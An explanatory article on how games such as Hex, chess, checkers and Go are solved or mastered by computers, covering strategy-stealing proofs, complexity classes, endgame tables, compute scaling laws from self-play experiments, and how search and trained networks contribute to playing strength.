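In 1949 the mathematician John Nash showed that the player with a winning strategy in Hex must be the first player. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if playing second. If the strategy ever called for the cell with the extra stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

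This argument applies to boards of every size, but it does not show which moves are good after the first stone. Researchers have had to find strategies by search, one board size at a time. They solved the seven-by-seven board in the early 2000s, eight by eight in 2009 and nine by nine by 2013. For the ten-by-ten board, Müller lists a solution only for the opening move in the centre.

Shannon used a similar argument to show that White can at least draw in a version of chess where players may pass. White plays a winning first move if there is one and otherwise passes. After a pass, Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. Ordinary chess does not allow passing, so the proof does not apply to it.

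### Which games yield to knowledge and which to brute force

Can the number of positions and the number of games together predict whether anyone will solve a game? Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck proposed a scheme of this kind in their 2002 survey *Games solved: Now and in the future*. As Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, report, the scheme has four categories:

| | Few possible games | Many possible games |
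|---|---|---|
| **Few positions** | Any method can solve it | Only brute force might |
| **Many positions** | Only knowledge of the game might | No current method can |

Brute force suits games with few positions because a computer can examine each position once, however many routes lead to it. Nine men's morris, for example, has only about 10^10 positions but an estimated 10^50 games. Knowledge helps when a program can use it to rule out most positions as irrelevant.

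Heule and Rothkrantz object that the scheme does not explain which games researchers had solved. They compare the size of each game with the number of positions for which its first published solution had to store a move or strategy.

| Game | Year solved | Positions | Games | Positions stored in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | 10^30 | 10^34 | 2,929 |
| Go-moku | 1994 | 10^105 | 10^70 | 138,790 |
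| Nine men's morris | 1996 | 10^10 | 10^50 | 7.8 × 10^9 |
| Awari | 2003 | 10^12 | 10^32 | 8.9 × 10^11 |

Qubic is tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four-by-four cube, where four in a line wins. It has far more positions than awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, but researchers solved Qubic more than twenty years earlier. In Qubic and in go-moku, which requires five in a row on a 15-by-15 board, a player can keep making threats that leave the opponent only one or two sensible replies. A proof can follow these forced sequences and ignore almost everything else. Qubic is also so symmetrical that only seven of the 249,984 ways to place the first three marks are essentially different. Nobody found a comparable shortcut in awari, so the solution covered all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions.

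These examples support Heule and Rothkrantz's view that the available shortcuts matter more than raw size. But their alternative is harder to use as a forecast than the older scheme, which gives an answer in advance, even if that answer can be wrong. Nobody knows how small a solution can be until someone has looked for one, and Heule and Rothkrantz acknowledge that finding out which methods apply to a game takes time and effort.

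### What complexity theory adds

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. Since an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, theorists study a generalised game on an n-by-n board, with more pieces on larger boards. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any algorithm that plays this game perfectly from every position must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with n. The result applies to a version without the rule that ends a game as a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

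Generalised chess and checkers are EXPTIME-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Generalised Hex and Othello are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Tic-tac-toe is also PSPACE-complete when the board can be any size and players need any chosen number in a row. It is therefore in the same class as Othello, even though ordinary tic-tac-toe takes a fraction of a second to solve and ordinary Othello took a supercomputer.

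Any game on a fixed board is a finite problem. A table listing the best move for every position would give the answer in one step, so in complexity theory ordinary chess is as easy as ordinary tic-tac-toe. The theory leaves out the time needed to build the table, which is the main obstacle in practice.

The results also concern the hardest positions and exact answers. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but Nash proved that the first player can always win from an empty board of any size. A proof that perfect play requires exponentially more computation as the board grows does not rule out a program that plays very well with little computation.

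### How close chess is to a solution

Chess has exact solutions for positions with few pieces. Computers build these endgame tables by working backwards, a method called retrograde analysis:

1. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
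4. Repeat the last two steps until they produce nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

A chess game starts with 32 pieces. Tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, have existed since 2012, and Müller described work on the eight-piece tables as ongoing in November 2023. An eighth piece can stand on any of 57 empty squares and be any of five kinds in either colour, which gives 570 possibilities. This counts each eight-piece position six times, since any of its six pieces other than the kings could be the one added. That suggests about 95 times as many positions as with seven pieces, or about 90 after allowing for the squares where pawns cannot stand.

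In September 2026 Elon Musk argued with the website Chess.com about whether anyone will solve chess. *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026) reports that Musk wrote that the number of moves that are "not utterly stupid" is tiny and that chess would one day be "fully solved like checkers". Chess.com replied that possible games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 40 orders of magnitude, and that solving chess would mean mapping all of them. Musk answered that there are far fewer legal positions than atoms. Gomez points out that Chess.com was counting games and Musk was counting positions.

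Both counts are roughly right, but neither settles the argument. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, far fewer than the roughly 10^120 possible chess games but far more than the roughly 10^45 positions. Chess.com was wrong that a solution has to map every game, as the proofs for checkers and Othello show. Musk's remark about stupid moves applies better to playing chess than to solving it. If each ply has three sensible moves, an eighty-ply game has about 10^38 continuations instead of 10^120. A player can concentrate on the sensible moves, but a proof has to show how to answer every move by the losing side, including the stupid ones. Much of Takizawa's computation on Othello went into positions where one side already had a clear advantage. Müller cites the need to answer bad moves to explain why trained networks have helped much less with solving games than with playing them.

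Othello gives a very rough idea of the work involved. The number of positions searched there had about 65% as many digits as the total number of positions. If the ratio were similar for chess, a proof would have to search around 10^29 positions. At a billion positions per second, that would take one machine about three trillion years, or a trillion machines about three years. The ratio for chess could be much higher or much lower. Takizawa suggested in 2023 that chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thought that this might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

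Musk expects a breakthrough of that kind. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com*, quotes him as predicting that artificial superintelligence will find ways to "solve and compress" that people could not comprehend. Complexity theory does not rule out a shortcut for the eight-by-eight board, and Nim shows how much a rule can compress a game. Shannon thought chess probably has no such simple rule, because the rules of the game are arbitrary and complicated. A proof could still use many smaller regularities, as the solution of go-moku used forced sequences, but the size of chess does not indicate how many there are or how long they would take to find.

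## Estimating how fast the cost grows

The amount of computation a game needs depends partly on shortcuts that researchers may not have found yet. They can avoid guessing about these shortcuts by choosing one method, measuring how much computation it uses on small versions of a game, and working out how quickly that amount grows with the game's size. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex. Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so Jones could compare every machine with perfect play.

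### The Hex experiment

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from three by three to nine by nine, using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved about 2,800 copies of them during training. On each board size, every copy played every other copy 1,024 times, half with each colour. Jones used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each copy, and used matches between the best copies and MoHex to set the rating of perfect play at 0.

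Jones then looked at the best rating that any copy achieved for each amount of training computation. On every board, the rating stays at the level of random play until training passes some minimum. It then rises in a nearly straight line each time computation is multiplied by ten, and levels off at perfect play. One formula describes the rising part for all seven boards:

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400.

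C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and n is the number of cells along one side of the board. The rating cannot go above 0 or below the rating of random play, which is 570 − 270 × n. The table gives the values from these formulas.

| Board | Cells | Rating of random play | Random player's expected score against perfect play | Operations before any improvement | Operations for perfect play |
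|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | −240 | 1 in 5 | 4.9 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 6 by 6 | 36 | −1050 | 1 in 420 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 4.9 × 10^13 |
| 9 by 9 | 81 | −1860 | 1 in 45,000 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

Ten times as much computation adds about 500 Elo, and each step in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about 7. The six steps from three by three to nine by nine therefore multiply it by 7^6, or about 118,000, while the number of cells rises only from 9 to 81. The number of possible arrangements grows far faster. If each cell can be empty or hold either player's stone, that number rises from 3^9 to 3^81, a factor of about 2 × 10^34.

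Two other figures in Jones's text do not match the fitted formulas. According to the text, each step in board size adds 500 Elo to the room for skill and multiplies the computation needed for any improvement on random play by 4. The formulas give 270 Elo and a factor of about 2. The figures in the text cannot all be right. If each step multiplies the computation for perfect play by 7 and for the first improvement by 4, the ratio between them grows by a factor of only 1.75, which is worth about 120 Elo rather than 500.

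"Perfect play" here means matching MoHex in a series of games, which is much easier than proving that every move is correct. On the largest board, the fastest model trained for a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card to come within 50 Elo of perfect play, which gives it an expected score of 0.43 points a game against a perfect player. Training for the whole experiment took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, because nobody knew beforehand which model would be the fastest.

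### What a doubling of computation buys

Doubling the computation adds 500 × log10(2), or about 150 Elo. Under the Elo formula, this gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−150/400)), or about 0.70, against an opponent with half as much computation. Jones rounds this to two wins in three and compares it with a lottery in which each player draws one random number for each unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that each Hex player might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, but says the agreement may be a coincidence. The agreement is also only approximate. With ten times as many draws, a player would win 91% of the lotteries, while ten times the computation in Hex gives a 500-point lead and an expected score of 0.95.

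Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show how to compare such results between games. A player's strength can be written as 10^(rating/400), and its expected score against an opponent is its share of their combined strength. If a player gains a fixed number of Elo points with each tenfold increase in computation, its strength grows as a power of computation, C^α, where α is that gain divided by 400. The lottery has an α of 1, and Jones's results for Hex give about 1.3.

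Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero models on Connect Four and on Pentago, repeating each training run six times. In both games, ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation until they approached the best play available for comparison. The slope was less than half that in Hex. They also tested Oware, another name for awari, but had too little time to train those models fully, so the Oware figures are less certain.

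| Game | α | Elo per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the computation | Extra computation for 500 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | about 500 | 0.70 | 10 times |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 0.59 | 190 times |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 0.59 | 190 times |
| Oware | 0.37 | 150 | 0.56 | 2,400 times |

The number of moves a player can choose from on each turn does not explain these slopes. Connect Four has at most 7 and Pentago up to 288, yet they have the same α. Oware has at most 6 and the lowest α of all. Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex is steeper. The reason could be the game itself or the networks, since Jones varied both their depth and their width while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

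The benefit of more computation can also shrink while the rating rises steadily. In Hex, a player evenly matched with an opponent can expect to score 0.95 points a game after multiplying its computation by ten, and 0.997 after doing so again. Both increases add 500 Elo, but the second adds only 0.05 points. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a rating can keep rising without limit in some games, while a win rate cannot exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a larger computer no longer has an advantage for that purpose, though it would still beat the phone in a match.

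### Exchanging training for thinking time

A player can also use computation during the game. Jones took models trained on the nine-by-nine board and varied how many positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. Searching more positions made them stronger. With each tenfold increase in training computation, a model could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, down to the minimum search of one position.

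Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how many games the machine will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and thinking takes 1 unit per game. Training ten times as much takes another 9,000 units and saves 14/15 of a unit per game, so it reduces the total only after about 9,600 games. For a single match, longer thinking takes much less compute. According to Jones, this is because thinking only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions that could arise.

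Chess and Go programs have divided their computation very differently. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the chess program Deep Blue evaluated over a hundred million positions per second during play. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go, evaluated far fewer positions but relied on networks trained to recognize promising moves.

A weakly trained network can make up for its weakness by searching longer only up to a point, because each model's rating eventually levels off as its search grows. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) accurately extrapolates one of Jones's thinking-time curves with a formula that allows for bends, including the levelling off that a straight line would miss.

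A bigger network also needs more computation to evaluate each position. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four models the same computing budget for choosing moves, the larger ones could search fewer positions. Strength at first increased with size, but the largest networks fell behind the trend, and this happened at smaller sizes when the budget was lower. Anyone estimating how much computation good play takes should therefore specify whether the estimate covers training, choosing moves, or both.

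### Why small boards predicted large ones

Jones also fitted the formula using only the smaller boards and compared its predictions with results from larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error fell exponentially as the fit included more small boards. This worked because the curves for different boards had the same shape and slope. A larger board moved the rising part of the curve to the right and made it longer, but Jones found no board size at which the game suddenly became much harder or a new insight became available.

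Other games can change abruptly. Three in a row becomes easier to win when the grid gains a fourth column, which someone who had measured only smaller grids would have no reason to expect. A new method can also make an old growth curve irrelevant, as the binary rule did for Nim. Jones acknowledges that the smooth growth could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Even where growth is smooth, a small error in the rate causes a large error in the estimate over many steps. At 7 times per step, the three hours for a nine-by-nine board become about six days for eleven by eleven and almost 100,000 years for nineteen by nineteen. If the true factor were 6, the largest board would take about 20,000 years, and if it were 8, about 370,000. Nobody could check any of these figures directly, because MoHex does not play perfectly on boards that large.

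The slope may also be similar across tasks that need very different amounts of computation. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) compared a task based on recognising handwritten digits with the team video game Dota 2. As computation increased, the best network size grew at a similar rate in both. But a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 to use its computation efficiently. Predicting how much computation a new task needs therefore requires at least one measurement on that task, as well as the slope.

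The evidence for chess is less direct. Fogelson and colleagues cite 2022 work by Thompson and others, which found that the ratings of past chess and Go programs also rose with the logarithm of computation. Those programs used many different methods, so their ratings cannot isolate the effect of computation as the Hex experiment did. Neumann and Gros also extended their results to the original AlphaZero, which played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). If the pattern from Connect Four and Pentago holds there, a network up to a hundred times larger could have made the program stronger with the same amount of training computation. They warn that the pattern may not hold, because the games and the type of network are different.

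Tic-tac-toe and chess are different games rather than two sizes of the same game, so a curve fitted to tic-tac-toe can't predict how much computation chess takes. Shrinking the chessboard would not solve the problem either, because it would mean removing pieces or changing their starting positions.

Predicting the cost of a larger game is also different from reusing a machine trained on a smaller one. Jones trained new networks for every board size. *From Images to Connections* (2023) found that how well Hex networks transferred between board sizes depended heavily on their design. *AlphaViT* (2024) reports that training on small boards helped a network on larger ones, but only after further training on the larger boards. Transfer can work well in other tasks. In *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026), a model trained to find short routes through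 100 cities did only slightly worse on routes through 500 and 1,000 cities than models trained at those sizes.

### When a bigger network plays worse

In Oware, the largest networks that Neumann and Gros trained were weaker than some smaller ones. A larger network can in principle do anything a smaller one can, so the problem had to come from the training. They first suspected how the program represented the board. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same problem in checkers and proposed an explanation based on how often each position occurs.

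The frequencies of positions in games between AlphaZero models roughly follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word frequencies. In its simplest form, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. The pattern comes from the game tree, since every game starts from the same position and the games then branch into many different ones. The networks predict results best in the positions that occur most often. In Connect Four these are mainly openings, which are also the hardest positions to analyse by search.

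Oware and checkers are unusual because, as players remove pieces, many different games converge on a small number of nearly empty boards. These late positions become some of the most common in training. In Oware, larger networks predicted the results of late positions better than smaller networks did, but did worse on openings. The loss mattered more than the gain, because a short search can find the right move when few pieces remain, while mistakes in the opening do more harm.

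The largest Oware network at first improved on openings and then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros suggest that as the players improve, the likely result of an opening position changes, so the network has to revise what it has learned. The results of late positions hardly change, so the network keeps what it learned about them. This explanation fits the evidence, but they have not shown that it is correct. Removing late positions from training did not solve the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in checkers. Chess may avoid the problem because checkmate often comes while many pieces are still on the board, but they did not train any chess models.

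Larger networks can perform worse than smaller ones outside games too. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares 12 models for finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Six of them beat at least one larger model, and one with 9 million adjustable numbers beat one with 41.5 million. The shape of the network mattered as well as its size, so a prediction based on size alone would have ranked some of these models wrongly. An estimate should therefore use the best result found for each amount of computation.

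### Predictions tested in 2026

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct recent test. The researchers trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To give the agents Elo ratings, they had every pair play the same 1,024 versions of a game and counted the higher score in each version as a win. Each tenfold increase in computation raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These slopes are close to those for Connect Four and Pentago, but this may be a coincidence because the ratings come from such different contests.

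Zheng and colleagues fitted straight lines to training runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, then tested them on larger runs.

| Game | Operations | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1152 | 1111 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1393 | 1312 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2043 | 2088 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2267 | 2186 |

With ten times more computation than the largest run in the fit, one prediction was too high and the other too low, each by about 40 points. With a hundred times more, both were too high by about 80 points, roughly a sixth of the predicted gain. These are good forecasts for runs so much larger than those in the fit, but two games are too few to show whether growth usually slows. Predictions of the agents' average game scores were much less accurate, so a forecast's accuracy can depend on which measure it predicts.

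The overall trend in Craftax also included a reversal. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. In that middle range, agents were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fights they had previously learned to win. Replacing one skill with another needed little extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay with the same number of operations. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law applies to every environment, and they tested only one training method.

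Language models have passed similar tests. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a law that correctly predicted a model's text-prediction error in a run that used eight times more computation than any run used to fit the law. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that such laws are observed regularities and may fail beyond the tested range. The laws also predict technical scores, which don't necessarily rise at the same rate as a model's usefulness.

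### Making an estimate

The same approach can be used to estimate the cost of a larger task, provided that the task comes in different sizes.

1. Choose a criterion of success that means the same at every size, such as an expected score of at least 0.43 against perfect play. Measure it directly. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that a network's error in predicting the results of positions was a poor guide to how well it played.
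2. Vary only the size of the task. Keep the rules, the training method and the thinking budget the same, but try several network sizes at each step, because a network that suits a small board may be too small for a large one. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) combines many changes in its final training recipe and credits a gain in strength to a particular change only where a separate comparison measured it.
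3. Find the lowest cost that meets the criterion at each of at least four sizes. Repeat the training runs, since one run may be lucky, and record the cost of the failures too.
4. Plot the logarithm of the cost against size. If the points lie close to a straight line, its slope gives the factor by which each step multiplies the cost. If they bend or jump, a single factor will be misleading.
5. Leave at least one larger size out of the fit. Write down a prediction for it, with a margin of error, before running the test.
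6. If the prediction holds, use the curve for sizes a little beyond the test and give a range that widens with each step. If it fails, look for a change in the task or the method before fitting a new curve.

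## Finding out how the machine does the task

A curve showing how much computation a task takes describes one method, so it helps predict a machine's performance only if we know how the machine works. The machine's results may not reveal that. Suppose three machines have identical records at ordinary tic-tac-toe and never lose. One looks up each position in a table, one works through every continuation by minimax, and one uses a trained network to score the nine squares. If the grid gains a fourth column, the table has no entries for the new positions. The minimax program needs only the new list of winning lines to find the forced win for X. The network has nine inputs, so it can't process twelve squares until someone rebuilds and retrains it.

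A table requires computing and storing an entry for every position, while full minimax needs only the rules and enough time. Both are practical in tic-tac-toe, but chess has far too many positions for either, except in endings with few pieces.

### Searching part of the way

The alpha-beta search that shortens proofs also works when a program stops early and scores positions by estimates. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's best move is worth +1. Scoring all three replies to that move shows that White can get +1. If the first reply the program tries to White's second move leads to −7, it can skip the other two, because Black can hold White to −7 or less there. It can skip two replies to the third move for the same reason, so it scores five positions instead of nine.

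The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If every position has b moves, the search is d plies deep (with d even) and the order is the best possible, the program can prove that White gets at least a certain result by examining b^(d/2) final positions instead of b^d. To find the exact value, it must also prove that White can't get more, which takes another b^(d/2). One position belongs to both proofs, so the total is 2 × b^(d/2) − 1. For chess, with 30 moves in each position and a search of eight plies, the number of final positions falls from 656 billion to 1.6 million.

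*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) says that Deep Blue combined alpha-beta search with chess-specific rules of thumb and a complex scoring function that people wrote by hand. Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second, or about 24 billion in four minutes. That is enough to search about 7 plies with full minimax, or about 13 with alpha-beta and perfect move ordering. No program orders its moves perfectly, and real programs also search some lines more deeply than others.

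A scoring function can mislead the search if the search stops partway through a series of captures. If the last ply is White's queen capturing a defended pawn, a count of the pieces shows White a pawn ahead, although Black can take the queen on the next move. A small alpha-beta program that Bhaskar and colleagues built to produce training examples therefore searches three plies and then follows captures for up to eight more. It also tries captures first, starting with low-value pieces that take high-value ones, because those moves are often good and finding good moves early lets the program skip more of the search.

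In tic-tac-toe, alpha-beta search quickly reaches the end of every line of play, so it doesn't need a scoring function. Deep Blue's scoring function would have been useless there because it measured features of chess positions.

Modern engines also mix search with learning. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta and can examine over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, but a small trained network now scores the positions. Its developers train that network on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that chooses its moves in a different way. In April 2026, one computer rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

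### Learning by self-play

Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, which requires no human games and no handwritten scoring function. The training has four steps:

1. Start with a network whose numbers are random. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result.
2. Make the program play against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose each move. The search repeatedly follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network scores that position, and the search uses the score to update its view of the moves that led there.
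3. Adjust the network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices and its estimates match the results of the games.
4. Repeat with the adjusted network.

This works because searching usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then makes the network more likely to guess that move first, which gives the next search a better start. Generating the games takes most of the computation, because each position typically requires hundreds of network evaluations (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*).

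Switching off a finished program's search shows how much of its strength comes from searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament among chess programs, reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

| Program | Network's most probable move | Move with the best estimated result | With search (400 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
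| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

For each program, search adds over 400 points to the better of its two network-only versions. But Leela's network without search is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, so most of the difference between the two programs comes from their networks.

### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network of their own to play without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The resulting 15 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained the network, which has 270 million adjustable numbers, to predict these estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move with the network and picks the one with the highest score, without examining any replies.

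The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions, while programs play on; the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the tournament, the network was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

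The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it had not simply stored the answers. Ordinary games are a weaker test of this, because 14.7% of the positions in a sample of new games had also occurred in the training games, mostly in openings.

However, the network did not choose every move by itself. Its only input is the current position, so it cannot keep track of a plan, and in easily won positions it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The researchers added a rule that if the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. When a game ended this way, the neat finish was due to Stockfish.

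Later networks play better with less computation. Monroe and colleagues designed one that represents each of the 64 squares separately and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. They trained it on games that Leela had played against itself. Its rating was 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it scored every legal move. The first method takes about a fiftieth as much arithmetic per move as Ruoss and colleagues' network. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network inside Leela and restored the search, Leela gained over 100 points. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that an earlier Leela network, playing without search, won all five games against a player rated over 2100.

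"Without search" means that the program around the network doesn't search. Something like search may still happen inside the network, since it calculates in layers and each layer can build on the one before. Monroe and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Erik Jenner and others found evidence of learned planning in one of Leela's networks. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of the same size but different depth. The network with sixteen layers did best on puzzles, solving 81.3% against 54.7% for the one with two layers, and the one with thirty-two did slightly worse than the one with sixteen. Both findings fit the idea that the layers work through a position in steps, but the comparison of depths doesn't show what the steps are.

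### The method and the trained system

AlphaZero's training procedure produced a separate network for each of three games: chess, Go and shogi. A chess network can't play tic-tac-toe at all, because it has no way to receive the position or give a move. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' network reads a chess position as 77 symbols, and the program chooses among 1,968 possible chess moves. Each of these takes a piece from one square to another, so none can place a new mark on an empty square, as tic-tac-toe requires.

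| Machine | What it can reuse in a new game | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Nothing | A new table |
| Full minimax | The search | The new rules |
| Alpha-beta with a scoring function | The search | The new rules, and a new scoring function if the search can't reach the end |
| AlphaZero | The training procedure and the search | The new rules and a newly trained network |
| Network trained on an engine's estimates | The training procedure | A strong player of the new game to supply estimates, and a newly trained network |

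The last method depends on an existing expert player. Ruoss and colleagues say their network is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine that supplied its training data, so the method would be a poor way to master a game that no machine already plays well.

The procedure behind KataGo, a leading Go program that learns by self-play, can be used for other games with retraining. *Recent Releases of katagomo*, by the programmer hzyhhzy, offers versions for several five-in-a-row games and for ultimate tic-tac-toe, which uses nine small grids at once. These versions use networks trained for those games. Specialised training can help even within one game. KataGo's main networks can play Go on a nine-by-nine board, but KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that is much stronger at that size. It learned from nine-by-nine games that three powerful graphics processors had spent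 several months generating.

### Locating the skill in QUEEN

When a machine combines several trained parts, it is harder to tell which one supplies the skill. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built QUEEN, a program that plays chess and explains its moves in English. It joins one of Leela's networks to SmolLM3, a small language model with little or no special training in chess. The chess network processes the position, and connecting layers, called a bridge, pass its internal calculations to the language model, which writes an explanation and names a move.

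The researchers trained QUEEN in three stages. First, they left both models unchanged and trained the bridge on questions such as which pieces stand on a row or which captures are possible, either now or after a given series of moves. Next, they trained the program on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model that rated 2071 in their test. This produced an early version called PAWN-1, which rated 1782.

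The last stage had seven rounds. In each, the program explained a position and the positions after three promising moves, and another language model merged the three later explanations into a new explanation of the first position. Stockfish helped choose the positions and filter out explanations with worse moves, and the program then trained on the rest. The final version, QUEEN, had a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. The rating rose in six rounds and fell in one, but each rating comes from only 32 games.

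To find out which parts mattered, the researchers built two variants of PAWN-1. One had no chess network and received a written list of the pieces instead. The other kept the chess network but skipped the bridge training.

| Version | Rating | First moves without a serious mistake, in tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| PAWN-1 | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the chess network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the bridge training | 514 | 1.3% |

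The 514 belongs to a variant of the early program, so it should be compared with the early program's 1782, a difference of 1,268 points. Subtracting it from the finished program's 2697 would not show how much the chess network contributes. Nobody ran the seven rounds without the chess network, and those rounds might have recovered some of the loss.

The 514 rating is also not a real measurement of strength. The paper marks it with an asterisk and gives the same rating to another model, which lost all 32 of its games. A player who never scores could have any sufficiently low rating. By the Elo formula, even a player rated 1400 would be expected to score only about a third of a point in those 32 games, because the weakest opponent was rated 1978. The puzzle scores are better evidence that both variants had become much worse.

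Removing a part can show that a machine needs it without showing that the part contains the skill. The variant that kept the chess network but skipped the bridge training did no better than the variant without the network, although that training teaches only the positions of pieces and the rules of movement. Testing the chess network alone gives more direct evidence of where the skill is. The network rated higher than the finished QUEEN, so much of the skill was available before anyone attached a language model, and QUEEN loses some of it in turning the network's knowledge into words.

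In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the chess network 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN isn't simply copying the network. But an imperfect copy would also differ most often where several moves are about equally good, so positions with only one good move would be a better test.

Replacing a part can be as informative as removing it. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with ones they generated using a search program and templates, the early version of QUEEN rated 2115 instead of 1782. After three rounds of improvement, the version with the replacement explanations was still ahead, at 2497 against 2346. QUEEN's strength therefore does not come from the general language model whose explanations it first imitated.

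QUEEN's explanations aren't reliable enough to show how it chose a move, though asking for them would be simpler. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and gave its own 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues report that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board, so a good move can come with a false explanation.

### Weak spots in strong players

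Knowing how a machine chooses its moves also helps to predict where it will fail. Alpha-beta search has trouble with positions whose consequences lie beyond the point where it stops. In a fortress, one side has extra pieces but can never break through the other's defence. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which Black can defend just by moving the king. People see at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish scored it as winning for White until the fifty-move rule was close enough for the search to find the draw.

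The post adds that Leela does no better on such positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives a counterexample, in which a chess network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly scores the position as drawn. Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. A commenter on the post says the problem lasted so long because every change to Stockfish has to pass a test in which versions of the program play each other, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them had not added enough strength to justify more complicated code.

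KataGo has a more serious weakness, although it is stronger than any human in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat it 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

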